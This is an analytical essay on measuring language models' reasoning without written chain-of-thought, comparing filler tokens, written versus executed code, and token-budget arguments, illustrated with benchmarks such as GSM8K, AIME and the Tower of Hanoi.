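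The forecast from these trends, about seven minutes by 2028, has already proved too low. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the team ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks and got a result in line with AISI's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Astra improved most clearly on puzzles and other tasks that need serial reasoning. Its exact horizon is less certain than GPT-5.5's, because it scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and the suite has too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at chained questions, though still bad at some.

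Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know why Astra improved so much. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* notes that the public evidence is consistent with an architecture change that allows longer chains within a pass. Depth had grown little in open-weight models in recent years. If a new architecture did cause the jump, a trend fitted to earlier models couldn't have predicted it.

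### Counting to 300 before answering

Even without written reasoning, the same network can do different amounts of computation before it answers. Greenblatt put meaningless text, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. These filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the 907 problems from 45.2% to 51.0%. Repeating the problem five times gave a similar 51.2%, and for weaker models repeats usually helped more than filler. Repeats multiplied the time horizon by about 1.3 for models that could benefit from them.

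Greenblatt told the model in the prompt that the filler would give it extra space, so the wording alone might have helped. To check, Greenblatt promised filler and then left it out. The model scored 45.8%, almost the same as without the promise.

Each filler token adds a position where every layer can process the question, and later positions can read the results. This allows more computation in parallel but hardly lengthens the longest chain of sequential steps. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for this computation inside two open-weight models. They asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and read the middle layers as if they were about to produce output. The first number appeared at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer.

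To test whether the model used these numbers, the researchers copied the internal states at the dots from one question into another that added the same number to a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is good evidence that the dots carry part of the calculation. But with filler dots, the intermediate results formed across the layers in the same order as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, by contrast, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

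Filler doesn't always help. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested it on 13 models. Performance improved in some cases, showed no clear change in others, and collapsed with some kinds of filler.

| Model | Task | No filler (%) | Filler (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
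| Gemini 3 Pro | Chains of three facts | 18 | 34 | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6 | 69.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B, animal names as filler | Four-digit multiplication | 90.6 | 0.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |

Some of the gains from filler may have little to do with extra computation on the question. In one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. Qwen3-235B still scored 60.7%, compared with 60.9% without the block and 57.3% without filler.

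Filler in the prompt uses no output tokens, so two runs with the same output limit can differ in how much the model computes. Even a short output limit can allow more than one pass, because the model makes another pass for each token it writes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a 32-token limit for its "single-pass condition", and noted that this limit doesn't enforce a literal single pass. It would be better to report the length of the prompt, any repeats or filler, and the number of tokens before the answer, along with the score.

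### What does a low score mean here?

Most current models have had a lot of practice at reasoning before they answer, so answering immediately may be unfamiliar. This can change their scores greatly. Qwen3.5-397B got none of the four-digit multiplications right when Baherwani and colleagues gave it only instructions, but 90.6% when they also showed it ten questions with bare answers, which can't have taught it to multiply. Its collapse with animal names was also at least partly a failure of format, because it stopped giving short answers and produced very long outputs.

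Gemini 3 Pro shows the same sensitivity on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems. It scored 53% normally, 32% with filler and 68% with the problem repeated ten times. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt started its answer for it and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some of its recorded failures may therefore be replies that included reasoning rather than arithmetic mistakes.

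A model's score can also rise if it reasons in text when asked to write only filler. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write its own filler before answering arithmetic questions, it reasoned in 61% of its outputs. They discarded those outputs, but the model had tended to reason on the harder problems, so it scored 67.4% on an easier set. Starting the reply for it with "Answer:" nearly eliminated the reasoning and lowered the score to about 58%. Providers don't let testers start the reply for some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so scores for those models deserve more suspicion.

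Even when a model knows the format and obeys the ban on written reasoning, a low score doesn't show which ability it lacks. Models scored near chance on Greenblatt's questions that chain four facts. But Opus 4.5 answered more than 75% of the four-link questions correctly when the prompt included tables of all the facts and repeated both the tables and the question. So its trouble with the original questions probably lay largely in recalling the facts without writing them down, rather than in following four links.

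A horizon in minutes also doesn't show which tasks people do quickly but models fail. Someone who knows that Mozart died at 35 can answer "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" in a few seconds, but Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 got only 54% of such questions right without filler.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) give a cleaner example in *The Depth Ceiling*. They listed the connections in graphs where several equally long branches leave a central point, and asked models which first step leads to a given endpoint. One graph had only 13 points, the central one and two branches of six. A person could trace the connections back from the endpoint, probably in well under a minute, though Xu and colleagues didn't time anyone. Without examples in the prompt, no model beat chance on branches of six. With examples, GPT-5.4 beat chance on branches of up to seven, but that doesn't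 mean it solved them reliably.

An unfamiliar format is a less convincing explanation here, because the models handled wider graphs with shorter branches, and further training didn't remove the limit. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve graphs up to length five, but performed at chance on length six even after training directly on it. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out each step back from the endpoint, the models solved graphs that required 20 steps.

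Even so, the failure at length six doesn't show that the networks were too shallow. Models that learned from graphs of length five stayed above chance on graphs as long as eight, including lengths they could not learn when trained on them directly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the method when training scores only the final answer. In earlier work they cite, even small networks trained on a mix of short and long paths could trace at least 15 steps in a single pass.

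## Does the gain from code come from writing it or from running it?

A model that can't follow a long chain of steps in a single pass can often write a short program that does. Giving the model an interpreter changes two things at once. The model writes its solution as a program, and a computer runs it. Either change could raise the score. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by letting models write code but not running it, and the results are easy to misread.

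### Two hundred loaves of bread

Gao and colleagues tested program-aided language models (PAL) in 2022, mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. In one of their word problems, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A model that reasoned in text added up the sales to get 132, but then subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them, so it calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 instead of 74.

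With PAL, the model writes a program along these lines and leaves the calculation to Python:

```
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter outputs 74, but running the program didn't correct the mistake. The arithmetic in the text solution was right, and Python would also have output 62 if the program had subtracted the returned loaves. So if code helped here, it helped the model set up the problem.

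On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems like this one, Codex solved 19.7% when it answered at once, 65.6% when it reasoned in text and 72.0% with PAL. The gap between text reasoning and PAL was much wider on GSM-Hard, where Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Text reasoning solved 23.1% of these problems and PAL solved 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 text solutions they checked, the reasoning was nearly identical to that in the solution to the original problem, so the larger numbers mostly caused errors in arithmetic.

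GSM-Hard is a slightly unfair test, because most of its answer key came from PAL's own programs. Some of its problems also make no sense, such as one about a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red. But code also did better than text on other benchmarks. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested much the same method on eight sets of mathematics and finance questions and reported an average gain of about 12% over text reasoning.

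How the model writes its program matters too. When the examples in the prompt showed a single expression, such as `5 + 2 + 2`, instead of named steps, PAL's score on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 47.8%. Replacing descriptive variable names with single letters lowered the score from 71.8% to 59.0%, which was worse than text reasoning. Python treats both kinds of name alike, so the model must have written worse programs. An older model weak at code, text-davinci-001, solved 26.5% of the problems in text and only 8.6% with PAL.

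### Asking the model to be the interpreter

Gao and colleagues also had Codex write the program and then state its output without running it. The score fell to 23.2%, and they concluded that models could plan a solution but were "still incapable" of executing one. That conclusion is too strong, because the same model solved 65.6% of the same problems in text, which involves much the same arithmetic.

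The examples in the prompt explain most of the difference. Each showed a finished program followed by the answer, such as `ans = 9`, with no intermediate results. For the bakery problem, the model would have had no place to write that 93 + 39 = 132. Apart from having the program in its context, it was answering without written reasoning, and it scored only 3.5 points more than when it answered directly.

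Four conditions are needed to separate the effects of writing and running code:

| Condition | What carries out the steps | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The model | |
| Code not run | The model, following its program | The form of the solution, and the work of simulating a program |
| Code run once | The interpreter | Exact execution |
| Code run and revised | The interpreter, several times | Results and error messages to react to, and more model calls |

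The delegation gain from running code once then splits into two parts:

**A(run) − A(text) = [A(not run) − A(text)] + [A(run) − A(not run)]**

For PAL on GSM8K, this gives 6.4 = −42.4 + 48.8. The program and the interpreter together added 6.4 points to what the model could already do in text. Most of the 48.8 points gained from the interpreter make up for a handicap that the test imposed by making the model simulate its program without writing anything down.

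### Lines that no interpreter can run

Some steps are easy to name in code but very hard to program, so the model sometimes has to do part of the interpreter's job. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a system for such cases in *Chain of Code*. It runs a program line by line, using Python where it can. When a line fails, the model reads the question, the earlier lines and the current values of the variables, and writes the new values. Python then continues with the next line.

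One task is to count the fruits among an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums. The program calls an undefined function named `is_fruit`. The model decides whether each object is a fruit, and Python adds up the total, which is 7.

Li and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks chosen for their difficulty. The full system scored 84%, compared with 72% for reasoning in text. Using Python alone lowered the score to 48%, because every program with an undefined function failed. When the model simulated the whole program, it scored 63% if it wrote out the variables' values along the way and 57% if it gave only the final answer.

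Removing Python therefore lowered the score by 21 points, and removing the model's simulation lowered it by 36. These drops can't be read as each part's share of the gain, because the two parts mattered on different tasks. On language tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, the full system and plain text both scored 74%. On algorithmic tasks, the full system scored 95%, compared with 71% for plain text.

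Individual tasks differed even more. On arithmetic problems such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)), the model got 48% right in text, none when it simulated its program and wrote out the values, and all when Python ran the code. The program probably contained little more than the problem itself, so simulating it line by line didn't break the calculation into smaller steps.

Another task asks when someone could have gone somewhere, given what they did during the day. Reasoning in text scored 60%, running the program in Python scored 93%, and having the model simulate the program scored 99%. The gain here clearly came from writing the solution as code, though the examples in the prompt may account for some of it, because the code and text versions used different worked solutions.

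### An imaginary interpreter on AIME problems

In *Chain of Methodologies*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran an ablation whose conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. In their system, a model repeatedly picks and applies a method from a list that includes analysis, coding and validation. When it picks coding, it writes a program and guesses the output. The harness then runs the program and replaces the guess with the real output.

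Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 933 AIME problems. The full system solved 25.4%. Without the interpreter, the guesses stayed in place and the score fell to 14.1%. When they instead removed coding from the list, so the model worked in text, it solved 23.3%.

How much the interpreter adds depends on what the model does without it. The model scored 25.4% with an interpreter and 14.1% when it had to guess the outputs of its programs, so by this comparison the interpreter seems to account for almost half of the full score. But a model without an interpreter doesn't have to write programs. When it could work in text instead, it lost only 2.1 points, or about 20 problems, which could be chance. Guessing outputs was worse than not coding, and worse than an ordinary chain of thought, which solved about 20%.

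| Test | Text only (%) | Code not run (%) | Code run (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Codex, answer only | 65.6 | 23.2 | 72.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| GSM8K, text-davinci-003, answer only | 63 | 22 | 71 | Li and colleagues |
| GSM8K, text-davinci-003, values written out | 63 | 45 | 71 | Li and colleagues |
| BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4 | 78 | 75 | 82 | Li and colleagues |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 14.1 | 25.4 | Liu and colleagues |

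In every row, the model did worse when it simulated its code than when it worked in text. Part of the reason is that it had no room to write intermediate values. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 rose from 22% to 45% when it could write them out, still well below its 63% in text. The AIME test limited each model call to 1,024 tokens, which had to hold both the program and the guess.

A program that works well on a computer is often a bad procedure to follow by hand. The line of Python that adds up the primes below 10,000 performs more than 70,000 divisions on the primes alone. A model working in text can recall the small primes, skip the even numbers and use any formula it knows. Once it has written the program and has to state what the program prints, it may follow a method it would not otherwise have used.

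A wrong guess can cause further errors when later steps build on it. In Liu and colleagues' system, the guessed output is added to the history that the model reads before its next step, so the model can check a conclusion against a number that no program produced.

The interpreter may also retrieve information. On a set of questions that required looking up facts, the model ran its searches through Python, so removing the interpreter also removed search. The prompt told the model to simulate the search results, so it had to make up the facts it was looking for, and its score fell from 0.42 to 0.25. This drop shows the value of the information but is weak evidence about the value of exact execution.

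With newer methods, simulating code doesn't always do worse than reasoning in text. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, compared text reasoning, code simulated by the model and code run by an interpreter on 40 algorithmic tasks. Running the code beat text by 31.6 points, while simulating it beat text by only 0.15. They also had another model reconstruct text reasoning from the programs, and the reconstructed reasoning performed about as well as the original. This is the clearest evidence that, on tasks with a lot of calculation, the gain comes from running the code. It doesn't rule out a benefit from writing code on other tasks, such as the one about people's daily movements.

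### How well do models predict what a program will do?

A score for "code not run" depends on how well the model can simulate programs, and reasoning models can now simulate short ones well. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 427 short pieces of code. The models predicted 85% to 98% of the results correctly. A calculation tool corrected 58% of the computation errors, so some errors that looked like bad arithmetic needed more than a calculator.

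Longer runs are harder for models to predict. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) used 400 cases from 371 programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. Each program had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. In one case, a loop ran 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models had to predict, without tools, what the program would print. For the long input, they also had to give the values of certain variables when the loop ended.

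| Model | Reasoning setting | Short run (%) | Long run (%) | Variables after the loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0 | 77.0 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | 91.5 | 71.0 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

Even with high reasoning, some programs were too hard for nearly every model. On 30 inputs to one routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the other models got none right.

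Models may also predict the output without following the program. They predicted what a long run prints more accurately than they gave the variables' values after the loop in the same run. A model that recognises the algorithm, or finds a formula for its result, can skip the intermediate steps. The gap doesn't prove that models did this, because the questions about variables also asked for several values in a fixed format.

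In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a small programming language with its formal rules, then changed the rules so that, for example, + meant subtraction. A 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek correctly predicted the final values of 95% of short human-written programs with the usual meanings, but only 3% with the meanings swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 99% to 98% on these programs, but from 69% to 39% on long, convoluted programs produced by a generator. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's predictions also became substantially worse when the testers altered the inputs or rewrote the programs without changing their meaning.

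In the "code not run" condition, a model has the advantage of working with its own program. *ReMind* (2025) found that five models each predicted the results of their own code better than the results of other models' code. DeepSeek-V3 got 85.5% right on its own programs and about 48% to 55% on the others'. Tests that give a model programs it didn't write may therefore understate how well it would simulate its own.

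Part of this advantage may come from the model having the question that the program was written to answer. If the model's program contains a bug, an interpreter would return the wrong answer, but the model can ignore the bug and answer the question correctly. A tester who counts correct answers would then score the model's failure to follow its program as a success.

Training can make a model better at predicting what programs output without making it better at software work. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment in which Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter model on records of Python programs running. The model's accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, while its score on a benchmark of real software repairs went from 18.6% to 18.4%. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that models trained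 both to solve programming problems and to predict outputs can reliably predict what their own solutions will do. Running its programs in an interpreter would therefore seem to help a model less after this training, even if it wrote the same programs.

### Keeping the program and taking away the interpreter

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested whether having a working program is any use when the model can't run it. Their task is to recover a hidden formula one term at a time. The model sees the first *g* terms and 32 rows of zeros and ones, each with a label

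**y = a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_gM_g ⊕ M_(g+1)**

⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of the terms are 1. Each *M* is 1 when three particular bits out of twelve are all 1, and each *a* switches a known term on or off in that row. The model has to identify the three bits in the next term, *M*_(g+1). There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

The method is the same however many terms there are. The model works out the known terms in every row and cancels them from the label, which leaves the value of the new term. It then looks for the three bits that are 1 in every row where that value is 1. About half of the switches are on, so cancelling takes roughly 500 term evaluations when 31 terms are known and 4,000 when 255 are. A program needs only a loop to do this, and it hardly gets longer as *g* grows.

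GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort, gave these numbers of correct answers:

| Known terms | Sol, no tools | Sol, with code | Opus, no tools | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms were server errors. The gain from delegation is very large, and chance can't explain it, but it doesn't show whether the models benefited from running the code, writing it, or having several attempts.

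Koplow and colleagues examined this with Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, which could run code up to ten times. They took cases where a model had used code to find the next term after 31 known ones. They kept the whole exchange, including the successful program and its output, but told the model it could no longer run code. The model then received new data for the following term and had one attempt and up to three revisions.

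Over 500 trials per model, the 30-billion-parameter model stayed at 0.4%, which is chance, and the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.2% to zero. Having a correct program and being able to reason again made no measurable difference, so at this depth these models needed the code to be run.

The control is less informative about how much writing code might help elsewhere, because the models were also close to chance at this depth when they worked in text. If writing a program had helped a little, or even hurt, the effect would have been hard to detect. Repeating the experiment with 7 or 15 known terms would be useful, because some models still succeed there without tools. The revisions also gave the model no new information, since nobody told it whether its answer was right, so they don't show how much revision helps when a model can see an error message.

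### Running the code more than once

Koplow and colleagues tested whether repeated runs help by varying the number of tool calls, with 127 known terms. The 30-billion-parameter model often needed only one call. The 4-billion-parameter model needed several rounds of running and repairing its code before it could solve the problem reliably. So a second run helps more when the first program is wrong more often, and a model that programs better gains less from it.

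*Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) tested a wider range of tasks and found that allowing ten turns of reasoning and code instead of two raised performance by 21% for a DeepSeek model and 15% for a Gemini model. These gains can't all be credited to feedback from the interpreter, because every extra turn also let the model write more text. A fairer control would give the model the same number of turns and tokens but withhold the results of its programs.

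### What removing the interpreter can establish

Suppose a model writes the same programs with and without an interpreter, has room to write out intermediate values, and uses the interpreter only to calculate. The difference between "code run once" and "code not run" then measures how much better Python executes those programs than the model does. A failure without the interpreter is evidence that the model couldn't simulate that program in the space it had.

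It's poor evidence about whether the model could have solved the problem itself, which only a comparison with working in text can show.

Even the text-only condition needs care if the model learned to solve problems with an interpreter. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports two ablations of such a model. In one, the developers trained it to reason only in language. In the other, they trained it with code but disabled execution at test time. Both lowered the scores. Disabling execution shows how much the finished model depends on the interpreter, while training only in language shows what a model of the same size might have learned to do without one.

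With little extra work, testers could also learn more from the "code not run" condition by saving the programs and running them after the test. If a saved program gives the right answer and the model didn't, the model planned correctly but made a mistake in carrying out the steps. If the program is wrong, an interpreter wouldn't have helped on that attempt. If the program is wrong but the model's answer is right, the model probably didn't get the answer by following its code.

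## Why does the same number of tokens go further with an interpreter?

A loop that runs ten million times takes about as many tokens to write as one that runs ten times, but a model that works in text has to write out every step. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) use this difference to argue formally that some strategies fit within a token budget only if the model has an interpreter.

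### Strategies that fit the budget

Lin and Xu call a complete run of a model, from prompt to answer, a trajectory. Two trajectories are equivalent if they solve the same problem with the same core algorithm, even if one is in English and the other in Python. Most people would call each class of equivalent trajectories, written [*y*], a strategy. For the sum of the primes below 10,000, testing every number by division and adding up the primes is one strategy, whether the model or Python carries it out. Recalling the answer, 5,736,396, from memory is another.

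The cost of a trajectory is the number of tokens in the prompt, in the model's output, and in everything that goes into and comes out of the tools. A strategy belongs to a model's feasible support under a budget *B* if the model has some chance of carrying it out within *B*:

**[y] ∈ supp_B(M) if some y′ in [y] has M(y′ | x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B**

Here M(*y*′ | *x*) is the probability that model *M* produces the trajectory *y*′ given the problem *x*. Lin and Xu claim that on large enough problems, a text-only model has a strictly smaller feasible support than the same model with an interpreter.

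An interpreter never makes the feasible support smaller, because the model can ignore it and use any strategy that fits the budget in text. The proof that it makes the support larger uses an algorithm whose number of steps grows with the size of the problem. At some size, writing out the steps in text takes more than *B* tokens, however large *B* is. The program still fits because it gains only one digit when the size grows tenfold.

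This proof covers what fits in the budget, but not how often a model will succeed. A standard language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so the condition M(*y*′ | *x*) > 0 excludes almost nothing. In practice, the delegation gain can still be negative.

Lin and Xu also prove a probabilistic version, using a function that outputs random strings of *m* bits. A model that can call the function gets the right string at once, while a model that can't must guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The result is correct, but it concerns information the model lacks, like a phone number it was never given. It doesn't show that a program is a more efficient way to calculate.

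### The computation that nobody charges for

The argument about budgets assumes that the interpreter's computation doesn't count toward the budget. *B* covers all the tokens, but it limits the two kinds of work unequally, because every step the model writes uses tokens and the steps Python runs use none. If a tester counted each step equally, whether the model or Python carried it out, the second half of the proof would fail, because the program runs at least as many steps as the text describes.

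It would be odd to count the interpreter's steps the same as the model's, though, because Python can run millions of simple steps in the time a model takes to write 50 tokens. The interpreter saves compute on each step without reducing the number of steps.

The data also has to reach the interpreter. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which a single library call solves in "a few tokens". But the system has a million coefficients, and if the model has to read them in its prompt and copy them into its program, their own rule counts them twice. The total token count is small only if the numbers are already in a file or a short formula generates them.

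A strategy that doesn't fit the budget also doesn't put the problem out of reach, because a different strategy may fit. In one of the transcripts that Lin and Xu print, a model had to count the pairs of whole numbers *m* and *n*, both up to 100, for which a certain polygon exists. It reduced the geometry to an equation:

**m · arcsin(x / 2) + n · arcsin((1 − x) / 2) = π**

The model then had Python check all 10,000 pairs for a solution with *x* between 0 and 1, and answered 940. Writing out 10,000 checks would exhaust most token budgets, but a model working in text could find a shorter argument in a few hundred tokens. As *x* goes from 0 to 1, the left side goes from *n*π/6 to *m*π/6, so it must pass through π whenever one of *m* and *n* is below 6 and the other is above 6. There are 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 such pairs, and showing that no others qualify takes only a little more work.

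### Up to 256 attempts at each problem

Lin and Xu tested their argument with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They trained it to use an interpreter by rewarding correct answers to 10,000 mathematics problems, then measured coverage, which is how often at least one of several attempts was right. Each attempt could use up to 16,384 tokens.

| Test | Attempts | Text only (%) | With interpreter (%) |
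|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 (hard competition problems) | 1 | 35.9 | 51.3 |
| Omni-MATH-512 (hard competition problems) | 256 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences after 256 attempts are only two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH-512 is better evidence. With the interpreter, the model solved 79 problems that it had never solved in text, and failed to solve 9 that it had solved in text.

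The two columns differ in training as well as in access to the interpreter. The model with the interpreter had the extra training, while the text-only figures come from the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version on the same problems, and using it here would have shown how much of the gain came from training.

The same problem affects their most interesting claim, that the interpreter is more than a calculator. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm could solve each problem. The gap was widest on the most algorithmic problems, but even on the least algorithmic ones it was about 9 points after 256 attempts. The transcripts show the model using code to test guesses, which could help with abstract problems, but so could extra training in mathematics.

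In another experiment, Lin and Xu rewarded the model for running code earlier in its answers. It then wrote its first program after about 1,000 tokens instead of about 4,000, and ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Accuracy on AIME 2025 hardly changed, so the number of tool calls is a poor guide to how much a model gains from its tools.

### Fifteen disks

The Tower of Hanoi is probably the clearest example of a short program for a long task. The puzzle has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes, stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

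To move the largest disk, the player must first move the other *n* − 1 disks out of the way, and afterwards move them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move, and the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. This program prints all of them for 15 disks:

```
def solve(n, start, spare, end):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n - 1, start, end, spare)
        print(n, start, end)
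        solve(n - 1, spare, start, end)

solve(15, 0, 1, 2)
```

It takes a few dozen tokens. If a model writes the moves itself and needs 10 tokens for each, the costs are very different:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to write the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 10.5 million |

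Using code saves no tokens, however, if every move must still appear in the model's own answer. The model would have to read about 330,000 tokens of interpreter output and then write them out again, so by Lin and Xu's measure it would use twice as many tokens as it would by writing the moves directly. Using code saves tokens only if the program itself counts as the answer, or if the harness passes the printed moves straight to a checker. Adding up primes is different because the result is a single number, however many steps produced it.

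The puzzle also shows the effect of leaving the interpreter's work out of the budget. Changing 15 to 64 in the program would not change its token count, but a computer making a billion moves a second would then need about 585 years to finish.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit for state space models, a kind of language model whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. Such a model eventually fails as the number of possible long answers grows, even if it can reason at length and make one tool call, because its next output depends only on what fits in its memory. It can overcome this limit by calling the tool repeatedly and producing the answer piece by piece. One model trained this way on numbers of up to five digits could add 1,000-digit numbers. The improvement on the Tower of Hanoi was more modest.

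### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, the puzzle became central to a dispute about whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models without tools on this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

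The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every size of each puzzle, and Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves, and an attempt failed if any move was illegal.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Each model also began to reason less as puzzles approached the size at which it collapsed, although it had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had a fundamental limit that more tokens wouldn't remove.

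The researchers then put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following a procedure should be easier than inventing one, so they inferred that the models were bad at carrying out logical steps.

That is a reasonable reading of the Hanoi result, but the models almost certainly knew the recursive algorithm already. The prompt gave them little new information, so there was no reason for it to raise their scores. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checker Jumping because its solution is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied tries every legal move and backtracks when it gets stuck. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution itself, so that test didn't separate execution from search.

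### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the move lists for the larger Hanoi puzzles wouldn't fit in the output. At 10 tokens a move, Lawsen put the limit at 12 or 13 disks for 64,000 tokens, although 13 disks already need about 82,000. The practical limit was probably lower, because the prompt asked models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. A full draft and a final answer would fit for 11 disks but not for 12.

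Models also sometimes stopped on purpose. Lawsen cites a replication in which a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A checker that accepts only a complete list counts this as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

Output limits can't explain the collapse in accuracy on eight-disk puzzles, though, since the 255-move solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that models typically made their first wrong move in these puzzles after about 40 moves. They have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

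The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The test used a boat with three seats for six or more pairs, and models scored zero on those puzzles even though they have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too, and pointed out that their models had mostly started to fail at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

Lawsen then asked for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Several models wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable score, but it would be surprising if these models couldn't write a textbook program.

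Lawsen takes that success as evidence that the models' reasoning was intact, while Zhang cites it as evidence that models can describe procedures but not carry them out. Shojaee and colleagues argue that tools would defeat the purpose of the test, because the models have probably seen the program before. They compare the test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand.

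They are right that reproducing a well-known program is weak evidence of planning. But they also ask how a model that can't carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code, and the hidden-formula experiment by Koplow and colleagues now offers a good answer. Models that almost never succeeded in text solved nearly every case with programs they wrote themselves. Koplow and colleagues point out that the prompt already contained everything needed for the next step, so the models' failures in text weren't due to a lack of knowledge.

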